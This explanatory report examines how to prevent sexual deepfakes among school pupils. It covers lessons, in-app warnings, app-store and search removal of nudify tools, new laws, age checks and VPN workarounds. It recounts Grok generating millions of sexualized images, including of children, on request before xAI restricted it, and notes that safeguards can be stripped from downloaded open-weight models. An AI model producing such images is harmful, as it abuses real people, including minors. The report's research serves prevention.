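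Until someone runs a better trial, a cautious district should assume that a couple of lessons on their own will stop about one in 20 would-be makers. For 1,000 pupils, two 45-minute lessons take 1,500 pupil-hours, the same as a year of Green Dot, which might stop three or four in 20. This comparison leaves out other benefits of the lessons. They tell victims where to get help, and pupils who attend can't later claim that nobody told them what they did was wrong.

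### What schools were teaching before the new rules

Ringrose and colleagues spoke to six teachers and four girls from eight British secondary schools; some of the conversations took place in the summer of 2025. The girls had all volunteered with a charity against sexual violence, which had trained them on gender issues, so they probably knew more than most of their classmates. Even so, when generative AI came up, they talked about ChatGPT and essay plans. Asked about sexual deepfakes, one said that AI could take people's clothes off but that she did not know exactly what it could do. The girls had never had a lesson explicitly about the subject, although someone had edited the face of a boy in one girl's year onto a naked woman's body.

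The teachers were not much surer. One principal thought adults overestimate how skilled young people are with this technology. But he also described several cases at his own school in which pupils had put classmates' faces on pornographic pictures, which no longer requires such skill.

A junior teacher said she had felt confined in what she could say about deepfakes because her school's leaders worried that mentioning the tools would lead pupils to use them. The worry is understandable, and no study has tested it, but silence seems unlikely to protect many pupils. Many teenagers have already seen AI-generated sexual content, and anyone can find the tools with a search engine. A teacher can describe what the tools do and what happens to the victims without naming a tool or showing how it works.

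The study had only ten participants, so it can show that these gaps exist but not how many schools have them. In theory, England's requirement to teach the subject should narrow these gaps.

### Warnings at the moment of risk

A boy who opens a nudify site in March may barely remember a lesson from October. A warning shown when he opens the site could reach him whether or not his school taught the subject.

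The most detailed trial took place on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people chat through cartoon avatars. About two-thirds of its players are teenagers. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports that CyberAgent, the company that runs the app, randomly divided all players into two groups in February 2022. A machine-learning model estimated which players were likely to break the app's rules on sexual grooming, for instance by asking for sexual photos or a date, and which were likely to be targets. The estimates were based on whom each player had contacted over the previous two weeks, not on the content of their messages.

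Each day until the end of June, the system selected up to 200 high-risk players from each group. Those in one group got a message and those in the other got nothing. The message told players that they used the app similarly to people who had run into trouble, and listed three rules: do not share or ask for contact details, do not arrange to meet, and do not send pictures of yourself. The comparison included more than 24,000 players.

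The table gives the difference between the players who got the message and those who did not. "Unclear" marks differences that chance could easily explain.

| Days after the message | Rule-breaking by women | Rule-breaking by men | Women targeted in avatar chats | Women targeted in direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 22% lower | 11% lower, unclear | 11% lower | 26% lower |
| 15–28 | 16% lower | 8% higher, unclear | 11% lower | 17% lower, unclear |
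| 29–56 | 11% lower | 1% higher, unclear | 4% lower, unclear | 4% lower, unclear |
| 57–84 | 14% lower | 2% lower, unclear | 8% lower | 18% lower, unclear |
| 85–112 | 5% lower, unclear | 10% higher, unclear | 6% lower, unclear | 8% lower, unclear |

An effect that lasts 12 weeks is impressive for one short message, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Takano and colleagues made 42 such comparisons over 24 weeks. Chance alone would make about two statistically significant, but nine were, all among women.

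It is less clear what the women stopped doing. Children also break the rules when a predator persuades them to send a photo, so some of the "rule-breakers" were victims. Women who got the message also used the app a little less at night, when most violations happen. The message probably worked mainly by making people at risk more careful. It is a lesson in self-protection delivered by an app, and it does not mention that luring a child is a crime.

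That may be why the warning did nothing for men. Takano and colleagues suggest that men had trouble imagining themselves as offenders or victims, and that telling them plainly about the law might work better. The result for men matters most for deepfakes, since most of the people who make them are boys. This result does not prove that a blunter warning would fail.

The message had less effect each time it was repeated. After a second message, women's rule-breaking was about a third lower for four weeks, then no different from the comparison group's. A third message had no significant effect. Players may have stopped reading the messages, or those who still qualified for a third may have been people no message would influence.

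Flynn and colleagues mention another design, a search engine warning that appears for certain searches and could inform people about the harm of sexual deepfakes before they reach a tool. Two projects that Takano and colleagues cite support this approach. On Twitter, prompts to reconsider an offensive post before publishing it reduced the number of such posts. In Britain, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, ran a campaign to tell potential offenders that viewing abuse images is illegal, how it harms children and what happens after an arrest. The campaign directed them to a helpline and discouraged some from offending, though a person seeking out abuse images of children is a very different audience from a boy who is curious about a classmate.

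A search warning would suit that boy better than the Pigg Party message did. It would reach him as he searched, and it could answer the excuses that perpetrators give, for example by stating that a fake nude of a classmate is a crime even if he means it as a joke or deletes it. The text should change from time to time, because repeated messages quickly lost their effect. The warning would miss anyone who finds a nudify tool without searching, such as a boy who follows a friend's link or taps an advertisement on Instagram.

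## Removing nudify tools and restricting image generators

App stores, search engines, advertising platforms, payment firms, web hosts and AI companies can all make nudify tools harder to reach. App stores have gone furthest. By June 2026, obvious search terms no longer brought up nudify apps, although less obvious ones still did. Public requests to undress women fell steeply after xAI restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026. But most of the busiest nudify websites are still open, even in countries that ban them. Researchers have mostly counted visits, advertisements and apps, so nobody knows how many children these measures have protected.

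### How young makers found their tools

The best clue to which restrictions matter for schools comes from the 24 young people in Thorn's 2024 survey who had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Of these, 71% had learned of the tools they used through social media, 53% through search engines and 25% through links someone had sent them. Most (70%) had downloaded an app from their phone's app store. About 30% had not needed to download anything, so they presumably used a website or a chatbot. Some named ordinary photo editors among their tools.

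With so few respondents, the true share who used an app store could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. It may also have changed since 2024, because the stores have become stricter.

Still, the figure allows a rough estimate of what removing the apps could achieve. In a school of 1,000 pupils with 20 makers, 70% is 14 pupils. If the stores removed every nudify app and a quarter of those 14 gave up, the school would have three or four fewer makers. That is about as many as Green Dot might prevent, and it would take no lesson time. If all 14 switched to a website instead, the removals would prevent nothing, but nobody has measured how many would give up.

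### The websites and their visitors

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, found 181 websites where a user can upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexual image or video (*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Together the sites drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest had over 9 million.

Those totals could be too high or too low. ISD included face-swap sites and general photo editors that lack safeguards, as well as sites that openly advertise undressing. Someone who visits three of the sites probably counts as three visitors. But ISD looked only at sites that ordinary search engines could find, and the 181 do not include phone apps or the at least 36 nudify bots it found on the messaging service Telegram.

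ISD also estimated how people reached the ten busiest sites, which had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share | Who could cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as a typed address or a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.4% | Web hosts |
| Search results | 40.3 million | 25% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26 million | 16.1% | Those websites, and the search engines that rank them |
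| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social media companies |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

ISD's 3.6% figure seems to contradict Thorn's finding that most makers had learned of a tool through social media. But Thorn asked how people first heard of a tool, while ISD counted every visit. If a boy sees a video about a site on Monday and types in the address on Tuesday, his visit counts as direct. A visit from a link in a private chat usually counts as direct too, because traffic counters can't see where the visitor came from. Social media therefore probably starts many more than 3.6% of visits. ISD's visitors were also of all ages, and teenagers may behave differently.

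The published traffic counts can't be combined to show a trend because they almost certainly cover three different lists of ten sites. In late 2025 Indicator reported that ten leading sites had received more than 10 million visits that October. ISD's ten sites had about 54 million visits a month over the following winter. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported more than 38 million visits to ten sites in October 2026. Indicator's comparison within its own list is sounder, and it found a rise of 4% in six months. Overall traffic was about the same after the press coverage and enforcement of 2025, although visits to one of the best-known tools more than doubled.

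### App stores

The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates technology companies, tested the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. In January, according to ISD, it found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The companies then deleted most of them. In April, the group searched both stores for words such as "nudify". *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) reported that about 40% of the top results could digitally undress a woman. The stores also helped people find these apps, as Apple sometimes placed an advertisement for one above the search results and autocomplete suggested similar searches.

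ISD's own searches suggest that the stores then acted. In March 2026 its researchers easily found nudify apps in both stores, but in June the same search terms turned up none. In July San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Google told KQED that it had suspended all five of the listed apps in its store, suspended hundreds of others, and restricted searches for words like "nudify" (*Nearly Half of Teens Report Seeing AI Sexual Content*).

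The group's third test, in October, shows the limits of this approach. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), researchers opened two Apple accounts and two Google accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy. They ran 14 searches on each account and tried the first 15 apps that came up each time, using AI-generated photos of fictional women. Both stores blocked four of the most explicit search terms, but more general searches still led to apps that could undress the woman in a photo or put her in a sexual video. The four accounts reached 135 such apps in total. Even with parental controls switched on, the accounts could download 24 of them from Apple and 51 from Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

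The rise from 38 apps in April to 135 in October does not show that the problem grew, because the October researchers used much broader search terms and so found more general-purpose apps. Their total also includes apps that could produce bikini or lingerie images but not nudity, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

The same breadth probably explains the large totals in the October findings. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but those totals cover all uses of the apps, including ordinary photo editing. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a campaigner's opinion piece, wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. Indicator estimated in July 2025 that the nudify business was worth up to $36 million a year.

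In the October test, apps that the companies removed during the investigation kept working on the test phones, so a removal stops new downloads but doesn't stop pupils who already have the app from using it. The test also found that the stores set age ratings from developers' own descriptions of their apps, so a nudify app can be rated suitable for a 13-year-old.

Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, the company announced a rule against apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule on hidden features. Hidden features seriously weaken store enforcement because reviewers can only judge what an app shows them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers in November described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like harmless tools but revealed a deepfake generator after installation. It is too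 early to tell whether Apple's new rule will catch such apps.

The stores have therefore made nudify apps hard to find by name, but users can still get them without much difficulty, especially a boy whose friend has told him which app to use.

### Search engines

Search engines have more influence over nudify websites than app stores do, but they seem to have used less of it. ISD searched for nudify tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, the three most used search engines in Britain, and each returned links to the tools on its first page. Many of the top results were articles recommending particular tools, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Such articles probably also account for part of the 16% of visits that came from links on other sites.

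If the search engines removed every result leading to the ten busiest sites, they would affect up to 40 million visits in three months. The sites would lose fewer visits than that, because some people search for a site they already know and would type its address instead. But people who only vaguely know that these tools exist could give up if their search found nothing.

The AI chatbots that many teenagers now use for searching did better. ISD asked six of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. ISD made only one plainly worded request to each, so the test shows their default behavior but not how they respond to repeated requests.

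*Targeted and Ignored* (2026), a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues on deepfakes of European politicians, recommends that the law require search engines to automatically remove all results for a website once the authorities have seized it. Shultz's *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026) had found that Google still listed 47 records from a deepfake site more than a month after its seizure.

### Advertisements and social media

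Meta announced in June 2025 that it was building technology to detect ads for nudify apps. By late 2025, Indicator had found more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms, at least 9,156 of them since September 10. In a later audit, Indicator found at least 11,336 more that had appeared since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of these.

Despite that seemingly high removal rate, the audit found that these ads had reached millions of users, and removing an ad doesn't undo that exposure. Removal speed would be a better measure than the final percentage. More than half of the ads (5,909) promoted websites or came from advertisers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Checking new ads against a list of known offenders is one of the simplest safeguards. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to get past its moderation.

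The fall from 25,000 ads to 11,336 is not good evidence of progress, because the two counts cover different periods and depend on how thoroughly Indicator searched.

Ending these ads would barely reduce the busiest sites' traffic. Facebook and Instagram together sent the ten sites about 855,000 visits in three months, 0.5% of the total. But an ad can introduce a boy to a tool he was not looking for, and if he returns to the site later, he counts as a direct visitor. For schools, that first introduction probably matters more than the share of traffic that comes from ads.

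Ordinary posts sent more people to the sites than Meta did. YouTube was the largest social media source, with 1.82 million visits, and ISD easily found videos there promoting particular tools. X (formerly Twitter) came second with 1.3 million. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 3,674 X accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times, often in identical words. ISD found such messages under photos of a visibly underage girl. On TikTok, one video suggested uploading a photo of "your crush". All these platforms have rules that seem to forbid such promotion.

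People keep promoting nudify sites partly because the sites reward them for it. Some sites give users free images for each promotional video they post, and others pay a share of what new customers spend. One site claims to have paid its promoters more than $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40% of the revenue they brought in. If that is true, those promoters generated at least $6.5 million in sales. Deleting one promoter's videos does not remove the incentive for others.

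### Payment and hosting

Cutting off payments would do little to stop a typical school case, because a boy who wants one picture of a classmate may never have to pay. ISD found that sites commonly offer one to five free images, then charge as little as 10 to 50 cents each. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites in December 2026, and six produced a nude image without payment.

Over time, though, lost revenue would make the sites less profitable to run and promote. ISD saw the names or logos of mainstream payment companies on many of the 181 sites, including Square on 39, Stripe on 27 and PayPal on 20. It did not check whether these payment options worked, and it found no evidence that the companies knew what the sites were selling. On the 28 sites ISD examined closely, card payments often ended up with cryptocurrency firms, where a bank's usual checks may not apply. Many Telegram bots take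 payment in Telegram's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google could therefore put pressure on bots that never appear in their stores.

Web hosting looks like a better place to intervene, at least in theory. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, serves 104 of the 181 sites, and the hosting company Vercel serves another 28. If both companies refused to serve nudify sites, they would interrupt nearly three-quarters of them. There are also probably fewer operators than sites, since ISD found at least 12 groups of websites that appeared to share an operator.

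Nobody seems to have tried cutting nudify sites off from their service providers on a large scale. Mantzarlis found in December 2026 that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google, as Indicator had found a year earlier. ISD warns that operators could switch providers quickly, so one company acting alone would achieve little. Shultz and colleagues recommend legally requiring app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they are serving. This would remove the advantage that less scrupulous competitors now have.

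### Laws against the tools

Most deepfake laws punish the people who make or share images. In 2026 several governments went further and banned the tools.

| Law | What it bans | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, Chapter 72 | Offering or advertising technology that makes fake nudes of real people | In force since August 1, 2026 | Up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use |
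| UK, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Supplying nudify tools | Became law on April 29, 2026; parts of an act can take effect later | Criminal |
| EU, Regulation 2026/1744 | Selling, supplying or using AI systems for intimate images made without consent, or for child sexual abuse material | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, while Texas and California have passed narrower laws aimed at operators. The text from the Minnesota Legislature sets a maximum penalty of $500,000 for each violation, although FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* reports that figure as a minimum. A site that let 100 people in Minnesota make one image each could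 owe up to $50 million. Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, according to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026). The act seems to exempt technology that requires real technical or artistic skill from the user, which protects makers of ordinary photo editing software but probably also exempts people who run AI models on their own computers.

The British act makes it a crime to supply a nudify tool, but the offense may not take effect immediately. The offense of creating an intimate deepfake of an adult, passed in 2025, took effect only in February 2026. A school or charity that wants to rely on the new offense would need to check that it is in force. ISD found that 163 of the 181 sites were accessible from the UK on April 1, 2026, four weeks before the act became law. Repeating that count would give a first indication of whether the law is working.

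In Australia, the government announced in September 2025 that it planned to ban nudify tools too.

The EU's ban has the widest scope. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to suppliers when a system is designed to make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or when it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the supplier has not taken adequate steps to prevent this. The second case would include a photo editor that was not intended for nudes but undresses anyone on request. The regulation also prohibits people from using any AI system to make such images. It covers only realistic images, so handling a crude cartoon of a classmate is still up to the school.

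On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still open in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and Shultz uploaded a realistic AI-generated photo of a woman to ten sites, and none rejected it on the basis of its content. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming they had consent. Because the woman did not exist, the test could in theory have missed a safeguard that recognizes real people. The researchers could not ethically test for one. They suggest that regulators get access to the sites' inner workings or run legal tests with photos donated by volunteers.

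One day is too soon to judge the law, but enforcement will be hard for reasons that will not go away with time. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), only two of the ten sites have a connection to the EU, and Belgium, Austria and Croatia had reportedly not yet appointed an authority to enforce the ban. ISD could identify 14 companies behind its 181 sites, registered as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One popular site had a British company, a second registration in Belize and terms of service under Estonian law.

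A regulator that cannot act against a tool's operator can still question the companies that lead people to the tool. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudify apps. It asked under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that lets it supervise large platforms directly. This may be the more useful power for protecting minors, since the makers Thorn studied got their tools mainly through app stores, social media and search.

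Earlier deepfake laws give some reason for caution. Shultz checked 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found that exposure to sexual deepfakes was no lower in countries with specific laws against them. This is weak evidence about banning tools, because those laws mostly punish people after an image exists and anyone in the world can target a politician. But it is a reminder that a law can be passed without being enforced.

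### What happened when xAI limited Grok

Unlike nudify tools, general-purpose image generators have millions of legitimate users, and there is little support for banning them. The companies that run them can instead keep sexual images out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and check each request before it reaches the model and each image before it reaches the user. These checks work because the model runs on the company's computers, so every request has to pass through them.

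Grok, which is built into X, is an example of what can happen without enough of these checks. In late 2025, a user could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok and ask it to undress her, and anyone reading the thread could see the result. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Not all of these were nudes, because "sexualized" is a broader category.

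On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying users. On January 14 it added safeguards against undressing people. ISD collected public posts on X that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, and counted more than 428,000 between the start of November and April 1. More than half were posted in about two weeks, between the end of December and January 11. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, or about 500 a day in March compared with more than 15,000 a day at the peak.

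These figures are for requests, not images, and ISD's count includes some requests that were degrading but not sexual. Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling the requests by March, so the number of new images probably fell even more than the number of requests. Pictures from December were still on X in late March.

The limits probably caused much of this decline, since someone who sees Grok refuse has little reason to ask again. But part of it would have happened anyway. News coverage of sexual deepfakes rose more than fivefold from December to January, and some people who tried Grok at the peak were probably following a fad. ISD also could not see private requests in the Grok app, and some people may have taken their photos to another tool. The Grok episode shows that a company can nearly shut off one source within weeks. But nobody has counted how many people switched tools, so we don't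 know how much abuse the limits prevented overall.

It also shows that xAI could have restricted Grok earlier, since doing so required no new technology. The company acted after a public outcry. Sherman noted that both app stores still carried Grok in December 2026.

### Open-weight models

These measures don't work on an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, because whoever runs it can remove the safeguards. ISD describes communities that share guides to making sexual deepfakes entirely on a user's own computer, which leaves no website, payment or app to block.

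Cui and colleagues measured how much of the abuse on one forum came from such models. They collected posts made between January 27 and March 8, 2026, on a 4chan board where people ask anonymous strangers to make sexual images. Software identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people in the posts. One family of open-weight models had made about 42% of the images, and another open-weight model 66.5% of the videos. These shares are approximate because they come from a commercial detector that guesses which model made each picture. They also come from a forum of enthusiasts, so they are weak evidence of what pupils use.

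More than half of the items (55.8%) showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward targeting people in the users' own social circles, but part of the difference arises because one of the main sites in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities as targets. Still, thousands of the images on this forum showed private individuals, and requests for private individuals outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one.

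Running an open-weight model takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer, especially for video. Few 14-year-olds are likely to bother when a website will do it for them. But open-weight models also reach pupils indirectly. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent users' photos to what they labeled as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a site doesn't need any AI company's consent, so only its host, its advertisers and search engines can cut it off. A boy with no technical skill can also post a classmate's photo on a forum and ask a stranger to run the model for him.

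Some restrictions on open-weight models are still possible. People adapt these models to reproduce a particular person's face or body, and researchers have found nearly 35,000 such adaptations available for public download, most of them on a few file-sharing sites for AI models. Those sites can delete them, although Cui and colleagues found that they are hard to remove from the internet for good. The EU's regulation requires suppliers to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way they released the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models. Makers can do the most before release, when they can still remove sexual images from the training data.

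## Age checks, minimum ages and phone bans

Age checks, minimum ages for social media and school phone bans limit what children can reach but leave the tools online. All three have had some effect. Visits to porn sites fell by almost a third after Britain made the sites check ages. Three months after Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%. Bullying fell after schools banned phones in Norway and in two regions of Spain. These measures are less likely to reduce sexual deepfakes, because almost no nudify sites check ages and one pupil who gets past a restriction can make images of any number of classmates.

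### How an age check works

Until recently, most sites only asked visitors for a date of birth, and children lied about theirs. Thorn found that 47% of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 had used an app or website before reaching its minimum age. Of those who got around a limit, 63% had misstated their age, 19% had an older person help them make an account and 16% had used a shared account.

Britain's Online Safety Act no longer lets pornography sites rely on visitors stating their own age. Since July 2025, sites where users post pornography have had to use checks that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the British regulator Ofcom, lists seven methods that could qualify. The most common is facial age estimation, in which software estimates a visitor's age from a camera image. The estimate can be wrong by several years, so Ofcom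 recommends that sites set a "challenge age" above 18 and require anyone who looks younger than that to prove their age in a second way, such as with photo ID. Sites should also check that the camera image shows a live person, because a child could hold up a picture or video of an adult.

Children can get around even a good age check that applies in only one country by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a phone appear to be somewhere else. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites that check ages in Europe. Only one seemed to detect VPNs, and two more checked every visitor wherever they appeared to be. A child with a VPN could get into the other 151 without a check.

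The larger problem is sites that don't check ages at all. On April 1, 2026, eight months after the UK's age-check duty began, ISD found that only two of the 163 nudify sites reachable from the UK verified that users were over 18. The duty can apply to such sites, and Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran one, £50,000 for missing age checks. But an age check would still let an adult undress a photo of a child, so banning the tool makes more sense. Age checks on porn sites are relevant here mainly as a test of how people behave when a site they want suddenly asks for proof of age.

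### What happened when porn sites began to check

Pornhub said its UK visits fell by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom put the fall for porn sites in general at almost a third in three months.

Some of Pornhub's missing visitors had gone elsewhere. Ofcom followed traffic estimates for 58 porn sites and found that visits to the sites with checks fell sharply, while 10 of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Other people hid their location with VPNs. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports that Ofcom counted about 650,000 daily VPN users in the UK before the duty took effect, 1.5 million in mid-August and 900,000 in November. Traffic estimates can count British VPN users as foreign, so the actual falls were probably smaller than they appear.

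Most of those visitors were adults. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) gives a better idea of what children do. With the families' knowledge, researchers tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of the children opened a porn site. Half of these children opened only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of all the children, reached at least one site without a check and so probably saw pornography. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they reached an age check.

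Ofcom changed its method between its first study and this one, so it can't say how much the 8% had fallen. Five children visited porn sites in both studies. Their visits to Pornhub dropped from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites in the second study. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the first study. In the second, he tried 25 sites and spent about twice as long on them, nearly half of that time on a single site without an age check.

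The American evidence is stronger on cause and effect, because states acted at different times. Louisiana's law came first, in January 2023, and 25 states had age-check laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub responded by blocking all users, including adults, in most of these states, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws.

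*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to measure the response to state age-verification laws. It compared each state that had a law with a weighted average of states that didn't, with the weights set to match the state's searches before its law passed. Three months afterward, searches for the main complying site were 51% lower than in the comparison, searches for the main non-complying site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The fall and rise in searches for the two sites don't cancel out, because each is a percentage of a different starting amount. Google also locates people by their internet address, so anyone already using a VPN is missing from the state's total.

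Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided that problem by using a panel of about 550,000 American adults whose devices recorded the sites they visited, even when they used a VPN. They compared people in each state that lost access to Pornhub with people in states that still had it, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had been spending on the 25 biggest porn sites. The last column gives the equivalent for a boy looking for a nudify tool.

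| Response | Hours | The equivalent with a nudify tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on a site that ignored the law | 50 | He uses a site that has never checked ages |
| Kept using a restricted site, almost certainly through a VPN | 30 | He makes his phone appear to be in another country |
| Moved from a restricted site to one that ignored the law | 10 | He tries the next search result |
| Stopped | 10 | He gives up |

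The panel included no minors and did not record private browsing. Brown and colleagues found two conflicting indirect clues about teenagers. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But desktop viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which might mean that children who used the family computer gave up more readily.

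### One pupil with access

Suppose 20 pupils in a school of 1,000 would make a sexual deepfake. If they reacted to age checks the way the adults in Brown's study did, two would give up and 18 would go ahead. The effect could be larger if every site complied. People had spent 50 hours on restricted sites, and they continued 30 of those hours, or 60%, by using a VPN. If 60% of the 20 pupils used a VPN and the rest gave up because they had no unchecked site to move to, 12 would go ahead.

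Hours of porn viewing are only a rough guide to how age checks affect the making of fake nudes. A boy making one needs a tool for a few minutes, so one successful visit is enough. But he may also be less determined than someone with a daily porn habit, and if he is only curious, he might well give up when asked for a face scan. Such a request did not put off one 14-year-old in Ofcom's study, who searched for "video for age verification", apparently to fool the software, and went on to visit 21 porn sites in an evening.

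He could also have asked a friend. Suppose checks stop 10 of the 20 would-be makers, and each of the 10 then asks four friends. If each friend has an even chance of being able and willing to help, the chance that none of them can and will help is one in 16. About nine of the 10 would still get their image, and the school would have about 19 makers instead of 10. This probably exaggerates the problem, since many boys would not ask. The real number would be between 10 and 19, and nobody has data showing where in that range.

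A boy who needs a friend's login to get past an age check has to tell the friend what it is for, and the friend can refuse. This involves a bystander even when the boy would never have shown anyone the image. Age checks might therefore work better in a school that has also taught pupils what to say when asked.

### Privacy and free expression

Critics of age checks mostly worry about adults, who have to prove their identity or age before they can see legal material. The digital rights group EFF objects that Florida's law burdens access to sites with adult content, and Pornhub's decision to block the whole state shows how heavy that burden can be. The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in June 2025, when it upheld Texas's law by six votes to three. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that a law passes if it serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech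 than it needs to.

The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues in a commentary that minors are especially good with VPNs, so the laws may hinder adults more than children. British data only partly support this. In one survey reported by Ofcom, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Some children will not have admitted it, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for most children to be evading the checks.

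Privacy is the other main objection. Few people want a record linking their face or passport to a porn site. Defenders answer that an outside company usually does the check and tells the site little more than whether the visitor passed. All but one of the porn services that Ofcom analyzed relied entirely on such companies. This protects people only if the company deletes the data, and Ofcom names compliance with data protection law as one of three areas where services should improve. The software can also mistake an adult for a child, and many services have no appeal process when this happens.

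Some people will avoid the checks by using riskier services. The Phoenix Center warns that free VPNs can put their users' privacy and security at risk, and sites that ignore age checks may ignore other laws too. Ofcom has responded by opening investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of the services have since added checks or blocked British visitors. But it estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 porn sites. Since January 2026, the number of the 100 most popular sites with checks has slowly fallen because sites without them are becoming more popular.

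*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that once lawmakers see people getting around age checks, they will want to ban VPNs, which many employees need for work, or the Tor network, which people use to browse anonymously. It adds that lawmakers may also want to control which operating systems people can install.

This last worry is hard to dismiss, because the most promising way to improve age checks is to move them onto the device. Brown and colleagues describe proposals for a phone to verify its owner's age once and pass the result to each site, so that using a VPN would not avoid the check. This could also help against deepfakes, since most of the young makers Thorn surveyed had used an app store. With age data from the phone, a store could block a 13-year-old from every app that can digitally undress someone, if it could identify those apps. Apple introduced age checks for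 iPhone and iPad users in the UK in March 2026, too late for Ofcom's study of children to measure the effect. Checks on the device may also require every adult who buys a phone to prove their age to use all of its features.

These objections deserve little weight when the age check is for a nudify tool, which has almost no legitimate use, but much more when it is for social media, where adults would have to prove their age to follow the news or talk to friends.

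### Minimum ages for social media

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents who ignore the rule face no penalty, but a platform can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government plans to double that maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

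Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has far fewer children aged 10 to 15 than that, so many of these must have been second accounts or unused ones.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) describes what changed for the children. The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the law and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform at all, with or without an account, barely moved, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

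Most of the children who kept their accounts did not need a workaround to do so. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account already listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly.

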